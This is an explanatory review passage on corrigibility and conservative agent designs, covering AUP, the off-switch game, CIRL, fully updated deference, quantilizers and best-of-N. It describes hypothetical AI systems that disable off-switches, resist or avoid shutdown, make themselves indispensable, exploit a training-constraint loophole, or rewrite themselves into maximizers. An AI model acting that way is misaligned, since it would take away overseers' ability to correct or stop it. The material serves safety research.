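*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses "conservative" in a different sense. Its agent tries not to change its own ability to achieve other goals, rather than comparing its plans with approved ones. The paper's example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its goal badly. The designers can correct the goal afterwards, but the equipment stays broken. Since broken equipment gets in the way of many goals, a robot that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve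 its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it what that is.

They called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It uses reinforcement learning, with a numerical reward at each step. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The designers supply a main reward R and several auxiliary rewards, each with its own Q-values. The agent compares every action with doing nothing, for which the symbol is ∅:

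Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The sums run over the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In an invented example, the car-painting agent has two auxiliary goals, and doing nothing gives a Q-value of 10 for each. Painting the car changes these to 9 and 10.5, so the penalty is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, or 0.075 after division by the scale of 20. Building self-replicating machines changes them to 60 and 2, for a penalty of 58, or 2.9 after division. If the main reward is 1 in both cases and λ is 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the reward after the penalty is about 0.95 for painting the car and about −0.94 for building the machines.

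Most of the penalty for the machines comes from a gain in ability. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses partly to keep the agent correctable. An agent can achieve nothing once it is off, so disabling the off-switch just before a shutdown greatly increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. Each agent earned a reward for a simple task, such as reaching a goal square, and each world had one side effect that did not affect the reward. The table compares an ordinary learning agent, full AUP, a version that penalizes only losses, and a version that learns without a model of the world.

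| World | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary | AUP | Losses only | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the conveyor belt | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
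| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The agents used 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards, and in a further test five were enough. These rewards contained no information about crates or vases, so the result supports the idea that the ability to achieve one goal is closely related to the ability to achieve others.

The version without a model fails Correction because it compares disabling the switch with waiting one step, after which the agent can still disable it. If the auxiliary goal is to stay on, then with the researchers' default discount for later rewards, its Q-value is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits, so the penalty is only 1. Comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown would make the penalty 250. The full method passes because the agent uses a perfect model of its grid to predict, nine steps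 ahead, what would happen if it kept doing nothing.

AUP needs a reward written by people, though that reward can contain some mistakes. The agent also has to compute Q-values for every auxiliary goal, both for acting and for doing nothing. Nobody has to read these values, so the calculation doesn't have to be readable or faithful.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to neural networks. They used SafeLife, a set of games in which patterns of cells live and die by simple rules and an agent can wreck them just by walking past. One network compressed the agent's view of the game into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward, and another network estimated the Q-values.

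In the most chaotic game, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without the penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. In the easiest game, it caused 27.8% of the side effects and again earned more reward. Results in the other two games were weaker. In one, it caused three quarters as many side effects, and in the other it caused 63% as many but earned less reward. When the penalty was heavy enough, the agent stopped moving.

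In these experiments, the training process calculated the penalty as part of the reward, but the trained network could choose its actions without calculating it.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) identify three weaknesses in the original method. It requires the best achievable Q-values for each auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the agent does harm. Their own method replaces the Q-values with scores from other sources, such as smaller language models, and adjusts λ as harm occurs.

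### Unfamiliar situations and learned goals

A trained network may contain no list of plan steps to compare with approved ones, but developers can still measure how far its behavior departs from that of a trusted model. According to *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), all the leading language models of the time were trained with a constraint of this kind. During reinforcement learning, developers penalized each model for departing from an earlier version of itself that had only learned to predict text. The penalty compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each output, so developers can calculate it without finding a plan or a utility function inside either one.

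Cohen and colleagues proved that the constraint can be weak in new situations. An ideal imitator that has never seen how people act in a situation can't rule out that they would act strangely, so it gives simple but strange behavior a meaningful probability. An agent can then adopt that behavior with little penalty. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The researchers also trained a real language model this way, and it exploited the same weakness. They considered the result bad but not catastrophic.

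The theorem formalizes Arbital's worry about loopholes. It also shows that good imitation does not make an agent conservative, but it doesn't address the judge that Christiano's argument relied on.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with caution built into its decisions. The agent considers many models of the world and gives each a probability. If it is "95% pessimistic", it takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than 95%, then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. It sometimes lets a mentor, who may be a human, choose its action.

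Suppose nobody has ever released a self-replicating machine. One of the agent's models matches the real world up to the first release and predicts zero reward forever after. No past observation contradicts this model. If the agent is pessimistic enough to consider it, releasing a machine has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or hands control to the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if its designers can't describe the event. They also proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls toward zero.

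The pessimistic agent needs a computed score, but no one has to read its plans. The mentor takes over and does something safe without needing to understand what the agent was considering, which removes the main difficulty with flagging. However, the general version requires far too much computation to run.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) simplify the design in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent believes that a huge loss, −L, is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, it could lose far more than it could gain by trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is large enough, the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has. The L that guarantees this doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognize the event.

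No computer could run this agent exactly either. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it might never achieve anything its mentors couldn't. And it might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

All these agents ask for help less and less often, which is not always safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, an agent that does not constantly query its mentor is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent's queries can then become rare while its performance approaches the mentor's.

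Researchers have also added requests for help to already trained networks. *When to ASK* (2026) describes reinforcement learning agents that consult a language model when they are uncertain in situations unlike those they trained on. Such an agent needs to estimate its own uncertainty, but it doesn't need a written goal or a readable plan. The advice it receives comes from another trained network, so the system's safety depends partly on what that network has learned.

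## Agents that ask because they are unsure what is wanted

A conservative agent asks about a step because it is unfamiliar. An agent might also ask because it doubts that it knows what people want, or doubts its arithmetic. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers do, as incomplete, possibly badly designed, and dangerous if it does anything large or strange without asking. If an action seemed to have enormous expected utility, the agent would think that its calculations "may be dangerously mistaken" and that it "should run them past the outside force", meaning the programmers. It would even doubt its forecast of what would happen if they corrected it.

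The article describes a hope that one simple principle could produce all of this behavior. The principle might be the same for an AI built by aliens, because it wouldn't depend on the details of human values. People might find it by having the AI imagine that it is prone to errors and is building another AI, then work out how it would want that other AI to behave. But if nobody can write the principle down as mathematics, people would have to train it into the AI, and tests on a weak AI might not show how a much more intelligent one would behave. Arbital therefore treats it as a backup to specific measures such as a suspend button and conservative planning.

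### Choosing and wording the questions

In Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*, a Task AGI has to identify outcomes in which its task is done, using instructions, training examples and answers to its questions. It then has to find a plan that reaches one of those outcomes without bad side effects. The user must be able to confirm, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

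The article mentions flagging inductive ambiguities, which arise when the examples fit more than one concept, as one aid. Suppose an agent has learned about pink cars from photographs. "A car with pink paint" and "a car that looks pink to a camera" might both fit every photograph, and the difference would matter only once a plan involved a pink spotlight. A conservative agent would choose a concept narrow enough to exclude the spotlight, while an agent that asks would describe both concepts and let the user choose.

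Examples always leave some of what the user wants unspecified, so the agent will have more possible questions than the user has time to answer. It could start with the question whose answer might most improve the expected utility of its plan. But it would estimate that improvement using the same beliefs the questions are meant to correct. In Yudkowsky's example of the overwritten music collections, an agent with no information that people value music would expect no benefit from asking about music.

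The agent also has to describe the outcomes, and its wording affects the user's answer. An agent that chooses its words by expected utility will favor ones that get approval. It might ask for permission to use "the most reliable method" and leave out the self-replicating machines. To prevent this, something other than the user's reaction would have to determine the description. Armstrong and Yudkowsky found the same problem in the display of a tool AI.

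### The off-switch game

The obvious way to make an agent doubt its goal is to give it several possible utility functions, with a probability for each. As Arbital points out, the agent would then average over the functions and go straight ahead with the action that had the best average. The doubt affects its behavior only if it can learn more about the goal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how a robot could learn about a human's preferences from an off switch. In the game, the human can't write down her utility function correctly, but the robot tries to maximize it using a probability distribution over what it might be.

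The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. It can act at once and bypass her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, in which case she either allows it or presses the off switch. She knows U, so if she is reliable she allows the action when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. The three choices are worth:

Act: E[U]

Stop: 0

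Ask: E[max(U, 0)]

E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, and max(U, 0) is the larger of U and 0. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, the robot expects to do at least as well by asking as by acting or stopping without asking. It expects to do better by asking if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose the robot thinks a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 and stopping is worth 0. Asking is worth 7, because the human will allow the plan if it is good and block it if it is bad. The robot would give up 6 units of expected utility by disabling its off switch.

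The robot has a reason to ask only if the human's choice is connected to U, the value of the action. If she allowed the action with a fixed probability q regardless of its value, asking would be worth q × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting, worth E[U], and stopping, worth 0. The robot therefore has no reason to preserve an off switch that is pressed at random.

A computed score is the one requirement of the four that the robot clearly needs. Nobody has to write the goal down in advance, and the human never sees a probability or a utility. But she has to understand the proposed action well enough to know whether she wants it, and the robot has to do what it proposed. If she approved "paint the car" without hearing about the machines, her approval would give the robot no useful information about them.

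Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make this condition on the human part of a definition. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue would be worse for her. The agent must keep her vigilant and obey her request. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not leave her worse off on average than a neutral baseline. Otherwise it could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They prove that an agent with all three properties gives the human an expected utility of at least zero.

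Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend with it. It could shape the conversation so that a user never wants to leave, or open a new window after the user closes the old one. Their definition concerns behavior and its consequences, so applying it doesn't require access to the agent's internals.

### Confident robots and fallible people

Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that the plan is worth +10, and the human gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. The table shows how the two changes combine.

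| Robot's belief | Human's error rate | Act | Stop | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for +10, 30% for −20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 70% for +10, 30% for −20 | 5% | 1 | 0 | 6.35 |
| 99% for +10, 1% for −20 | 0 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% for +10, 1% for −20 | 5% | 9.7 | 0 | About 9.4 |

In the last row, the robot does better by acting without permission. If it asked, it would gain 0.19 on average because the human can block a bad plan, but lose about 0.5 because she sometimes blocks a good one. With this belief, the robot does better by asking only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time, whereas with the first belief it would still ask even if she were wrong 46% of the time.

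Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a human who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derived the advantage of asking over the better of the other two choices:

Advantage of asking = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore asks when it is very unsure and her choices follow her interests closely, but not when it is confident and she is unreliable. Sometimes people would want the robot not to ask. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

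In the paper's simulations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, but past a certain point it also made the robot less useful, so designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it willing to wait reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of a personal assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. On average, booking at once is worth 40 and asking a reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, Rob should book without asking. Her answers might mislead because Rob mishears them, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.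 However small the error rate, Rob will stop asking once he is confident enough.

Rob would still be willing to listen, because he would never expect to lose by hearing Alice's answer and then choosing for himself. But with a 2% error rate, he would book the hotel whatever she said. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened asking to gathering free information, but Neth argues that deferring also means giving up the option of ignoring the answer.

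Neth accepts that it looks reasonable for Rob to overrule an unreliable Alice if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly. If Rob's deference depends on his initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, and this may be just as hard.

### Mistakes that the agent doesn't doubt

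The off-switch game is part of a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. In a CIRL game, also called an assistance game, a machine tries to maximize a reward function that only the human knows, and learns about that function from the human's actions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when programmers set up the machine's uncertainty incorrectly.

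In Carey's first game, the system chooses between a safe action, always worth 1 to the human, and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ, but the system can infer it from her orders. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty system then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever she orders.

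In half of those cases θ is 1 and the human loses 50. This happens in 5% of all games, so she loses an average of 2.5 per game this way. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, her average payoff is negative.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey. The system is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the human, but neither value of θ gives it a reason to stop. Carey then hard-coded the system to obey a shutdown order. The human can now order the safe action first and shutdown second, so she gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But the faulty system will take a route on which the button doesn't work if it can, and her average result is then negative again.

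Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a check for errors of this sort. The system obeys every order for a while, then tests whether its model predicted those orders. If the model did badly, the system keeps obeying. Carey describes a system that passes this test because it represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the human choose the good action again and again and scores its predictions as perfect. It then performs the bad action forever, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

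A shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed. Carey argues that it should therefore depend on as little as possible. Ideally, it would rely on a small module that programmers can verify, not on a whole set of beliefs about human preferences. The rest of the system would need some incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. Carey thought a design like this might be possible within CIRL.

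### Fully updated deference

Even without a programming error, an agent may expect to stop needing people. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that initially assigns probability 1/3 to each of three possible utility functions. It starts to favor the first and acts on it, and its programmers then walk toward the shutdown button. The AI concludes that the first function was wrong and assigns probability 1/2 to each of the other two.

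The AI believes people will pursue the right function, though less skillfully than it could. Its options might score as follows, using invented numbers.

| Option | Score if the second function is right | Score if the third is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the second function | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pursue the third function | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Pursue a compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
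| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is right, then pursue it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the last row the AI would shut down willingly, but with it the AI does better by staying on, learning everything it can from people and then acting alone. It can foresee this from the start, so it has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Arbital's article on the hard problem of corrigibility gives an extreme version in which a sufficiently advanced agent takes its programmers apart to find out what they know.

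Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed as an important limitation that the robot's only source of information was the human's use of the switch. If the robot had other sources, they wrote, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

One attempted repair, making the AI believe that it can't learn the right utility function by observation, removes its reason to defer. The AI defers to people only because it thinks their behavior is connected to the right function, and if that's so, it can learn from watching them. Without that connection, it will average over whatever it can't resolve and behave as if it had a single fixed utility function.

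None of this matters if the AI ends up with the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is instead to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. People tell it that if it lets them shut it down, they will at least get the color right. The AI asks their favorite color, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

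The post includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper and the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell objected that the paperclip AI was certain of something false, which could only happen if its designers had given zero probability to every goal that didn't involve paperclips. He argued that a properly designed agent would start with weak beliefs, act cautiously and ask permission while it learned. Staying on to observe people is also an action, so the agent would ask if it wasn't sure people would allow this, because observing them used scarce resources or blocked a railway line. Russell saw no problem with the agent staying on to observe if doing so was certain to be harmless.

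Yudkowsky answered that the agent doesn't need to be certain to stop asking. It stops once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking for, and because it can predict this, it will protect itself now. He expected that under any learning rule people knew how to write down, the agent's final estimate would be far from what people want. Russell thought a small error would be tolerable. He argued that if maximizing a slightly wrong function still gave people 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

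Russell also thought Yudkowsky undervalued the progress in moving from a list of human values to a method for learning them. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, he argued, but people can write an algorithm that finds it. Yudkowsky agreed that a method would be much simpler than the values themselves. But he objected that a perfect method would produce an AI that people could safely leave in charge. That AI still wouldn't let people edit it, so they couldn't add a line of code they had left out.

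The post concludes that Russell is right if the AI can't end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of human preferences, and that Yudkowsky is right if it can. Carey's sign error is a small example of such a model. No order from the human will correct it, because the system never considered that its formula might be wrong. Russell's cautious agent may be very useful while it is still learning, but its caution doesn't give overseers a way to stop it if it has learned the wrong thing and believes it has finished learning.

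Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether anyone could build such an agent. The post argues that the usual way of training neural networks has no natural place to insert uncertainty about a goal. Russell replied that this is true of deep learning but not of AI in general, and that DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero uses old-fashioned tree search alongside its network. Yudkowsky granted that such systems can pursue simple goals in a fully specified environment like a board game. But he didn't think anyone knew how to make one pursue real paperclips rather than webcam images of them.

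### Handing control to a mentor

A reader commenting on Arbital's hard-problem article asked whether an agent would take only small steps until it knew more if it thought anything outside a small target probably had a utility of minus a billion. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, with its imagined loss of −L, works in roughly this way. It is one of several agents that ask for help and have mathematical guarantees. These agents hand control to a mentor, or copy what the mentor would do, so nobody has to judge a proposed plan.

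*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier work on avoiding catastrophe to agents that must also earn a high reward. The table shows what each proof assumes and what it guarantees as the number of steps, T, grows.

| Agent | When it asks | Main assumptions | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | When the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case, or when that worst case is zero | The agent's models include the real world and the mentor's policy; real rewards stay above a fixed positive minimum | Eventually at least as good as the mentor |
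| Ebtekar and Cohen | At random, less and less often, and whenever its expected value is −1 or lower | The agent's models include the real world; real rewards are never negative | Close to the best mentor or better, except on roughly T^(2/3) steps |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | When an input is unlike those it has asked about | A safe choice for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one; the agent could learn the mentor's type of policy if mistakes were harmless | The total extra risk of catastrophe approaches zero |
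| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | In unfamiliar situations | Much the same, in a world without resets | The average shortfall in reward approaches zero |

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent decides whether to ask its mentor by calculating with numbers the mentor never sees. It picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, favoring those it finds more probable, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. It then compares this result with the best result it could guarantee by acting alone, plus a random margin.

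Cohen and Hutter also put a bound on safety. The probability that the agent never causes an event of a given kind before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here β is the agent's degree of pessimism, and w is the probability it first gives to the correct model of the world. c measures how that probability compares with the one it gives to an otherwise identical world in which the event ends all reward. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee, and a 99% guarantee would require a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor control the agent for a long time first would help, because the agent would become more confident in the correct model.

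The agent doesn't just learn to imitate its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and choosing heads gives twice the reward. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

Ebtekar and Cohen improved on this with a rate of learning and a safety bound that doesn't depend on the complexity of the world. At step t, their agent starts a period under a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. It also hands over when expected value is low, but on average this happens only a limited number of times over its whole life. Safety reduces performance, and parts of the bound on lost reward grow with the square of L. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L required, which roughly quadruples those parts.

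In the off-switch game, a person decides whether to stop the robot. In Ebtekar and Cohen's proposal, the agent's own calculation triggers the handover to a mentor, who can then shut the agent down. They expect this to be more robust than a button because nobody has to notice a problem first. But the handover depends on the calculation, so a sign error like Carey's in the line that compares the expected value with −1 could prevent it.

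Both designs by Plaut and colleagues avoid calculations of this kind. The 2024 agent never observes its payoffs and keeps no probabilities over models of the world. It measures how far a new input is from those it has already asked the mentor about. Each payoff is the chance of getting through one step without a catastrophe, and the agent's overall score is the product of these chances. The proof has to bound the total risk, not just the average mistake as in most learning theory, because a 0.1% risk at each step makes a catastrophe almost certain over 10,000 steps.

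The 2025 paper explains why an agent needs outside help. If an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, it can't work out which is which by reasoning, and it can't undo a wrong choice. A mentor can show it the right action. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent with a mentor can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor while asking less and less often, even if it never encounters the same situation twice.

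The bound on total lost reward grows with the number of steps raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions the agent needs to measure how similar two situations are. Halving the average loss per step that the bound allows takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

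## Mild optimization

An agent that asks for help may still search for the highest score it can get, and depend on somebody else to stop it when the result is dangerous. Another proposal, which Arbital calls mild optimization, was to make the agent itself try less hard. A mild agent told to paint one car pink would paint it and stop, without working to raise the twentieth decimal place of its score. The same restraint would protect other safety measures, since an agent that tries as hard as it can to minimize its side effects will probably find any flaw in how its designers measure them.

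### Satisficers

Giving the agent a goal that it can finish isn't enough. A maximizer is never completely certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps trying to improve its chances. If for every plan there is a slightly more reliable one that uses one more erg, a tiny amount of energy, it has a reason to use all the energy in the universe.

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, which in Arbital's version means an expected utility of at least 0.95. The enchanted broomstick could then fill its cauldron, see that it had reached the threshold and stop, because another bucket of water would not make its plan more acceptable.

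But flooding the workshop also satisfies the rule, as do all three plans for the pink car, which have expected utilities of 0.98, 0.995 and 0.9999. The rule allows the agent to paint the car and stop, but it also allows the self-replicating machines. The agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties, or on which acceptable plan its search finds first.

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer might also turn itself into a maximizer. An agent that maximizes a utility function will do at least as well by that function as one that only satisfices. If a satisficer can easily rewrite its own code, becoming a maximizer may be the simplest way to reach its threshold.

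BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's post, gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected utility of at least 9 paperclips. She is on a game show that starts with a coin toss, and if she loses it she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she will accept the 9, so she expects an average of 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for the 10 and average 9.

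Other readers objected that Sally could choose her whole strategy in advance and stick to it without rewriting anything. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that she would then act like a maximizer anyway. Another objection was that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. That seems right, but it also has no reason to avoid changing.

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer can approve of its own way of making decisions, so it would be willing to build another satisficer, but it can also approve of a maximizer. It could even start maximizing without building a complete new agent, because at many points in its own reasoning, taking the best option would be as easy as taking a random good one. Telling the agent to limit its effort doesn't prevent this, since a clever agent might build a maximizer to save itself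 work.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, a list of possible actions with a probability for each. The probabilities might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and selects from the top until the base probabilities of the selected actions add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by base probability.

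Suppose that people told to paint a car pink would paint it and do nothing more 90% of the time, paint it and guard it 9.9% of the time, and build self-replicating machines 0.1% of the time. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the top 10%, which is the machines (0.1%) and guarding the car (9.9%), so it builds the machines 1% of the time and guards the car the other 99%. The last column of the table assumes that the machines do 1,000 units of damage that the utility function leaves out, and that the other plans do none.

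| Agent | Paint the car | Paint and guard it | Build machines | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 100 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1,000 |

The average damage goes up by a factor of 1/q, and it can never go up by more than that. Let B(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer discards some actions and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so for every action

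Q(a) ≤ B(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of acting at random from the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected utility. This is because, when no action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q, an agent maximizes expected utility by raising the probabilities of the top-ranked actions by the full factor and dropping the other actions, as a quantilizer does.

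Arbital explains the quantilizer as a defense against an adversary that can make some outcomes terrible, provided that the agent's default behavior would still do tolerably well on average. If an agent always takes the same unusual action, the adversary can do enormous damage by attaching all the harm to that action. A quantilizer spreads its choices too widely for this to work.

The bound also covers building a maximizer. If people would do that once in a million attempts at a task, a 0.1-quantilizer will do it at most once in 100,000. Arbital describes this as the important advance over satisficing, although a quantilizer's stability depends on its base distribution.

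A quantilizer needs only one of the four requirements, a computed score to rank the actions. Nobody has to read the score or the predictions behind it. The derivation of the bound does not use the utility function, so the bound holds whether people wrote that function, a network learned it, or it is completely wrong. Overseers can therefore limit the harm a powerful agent does without being able to inspect its calculation, but they need a base distribution they can trust and a program that actually samples from it.

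### What the bound leaves out

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone who picks at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody can identify the rotten apple. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. The bound on risk is relative to the trusted distribution, so if people already cause a disaster in 0.1% of their attempts, a tenfold increase may be unacceptable.

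Ryan Carey worked out when the trade is worthwhile in *When to use quantilization* (2019). He divided an action's true value into the part its designers wrote down and a hidden part that they left out. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and its average under the base distribution is at most k, the quantilizer's true expected value is at least

E[U] − k/q

where E[U] is its expected utility by the written function. For the pink car, imitating people has an expected utility of about 0.982 and the 0.1-quantilizer one of about 0.995. The quantilizer gains less than 0.014 but multiplies the possible hidden loss by ten, so its guarantee beats that of plain imitation only if k is below about 0.0015. Since people build the machines 0.1% of the time, the machines could do no more harm than the loss of one and a half pink cars. Quantilizing makes more sense for tasks where a good attempt is worth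 far more than a typical one.

If hidden effects can be hugely good as well as hugely bad, even this guarantee no longer holds. Ordinary human actions might have large harms and large benefits that roughly cancel out in the long run. A quantilizer could keep the actions with the harms and drop those with the benefits. Carey thought this was the right model for a fully general agent, and that only imitation would then be safe in theory. He thought quantilizing might work for narrower tasks, but that experiments would have to show whether it did.

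Repeated choices cause a different problem. Suppose an agent types a six-digit code one digit at a time, and only one of the million possible codes opens a door that should stay shut. If the base distribution makes all ten digits equally likely, a 0.1-quantilizer always types the top-ranked digit. If its utility function favors opening the door, it types the right code every time, a million times as often as chance, because quantilizing makes each correct digit ten times as likely and the six factors multiply. An agent that quantilized over whole codes would type the right one with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

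Designers can avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) gives an algorithm for doing so in problems with a finite set of situations and actions, and proves that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The real world has far too many situations and actions to list in this way.

A quantilizer also keeps any bad tendencies of its utility function, in a weaker form. The results on power-seeking in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) cover quantilizers, among other decision rules. A quantilizer may also be of limited use if the outcomes people want are very unlikely without it. A concern raised on Arbital is that it would fall short of a very good future for the same reason that it avoids a very bad one.

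Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to be worth their drawbacks, because they restrict an agent's planning on every task, including the many where more optimization would do no harm. Training a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a writer for the research group Forethought, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

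### Best-of-N sampling

Developers do use a close relative of quantilizing called best-of-N sampling. A program draws N outputs from a language model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The language model serves as a ready-made base distribution because it gives every possible output a probability. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would rate an output.

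The program can return only an output it has drawn. If an output has base probability p, the chance of drawing it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than N × p. Best-of-N therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. With the pink-car plans and N = 10, best-of-N would build the machines 1% of the time, guard the car 64% of the time and just paint it 35% of the time.

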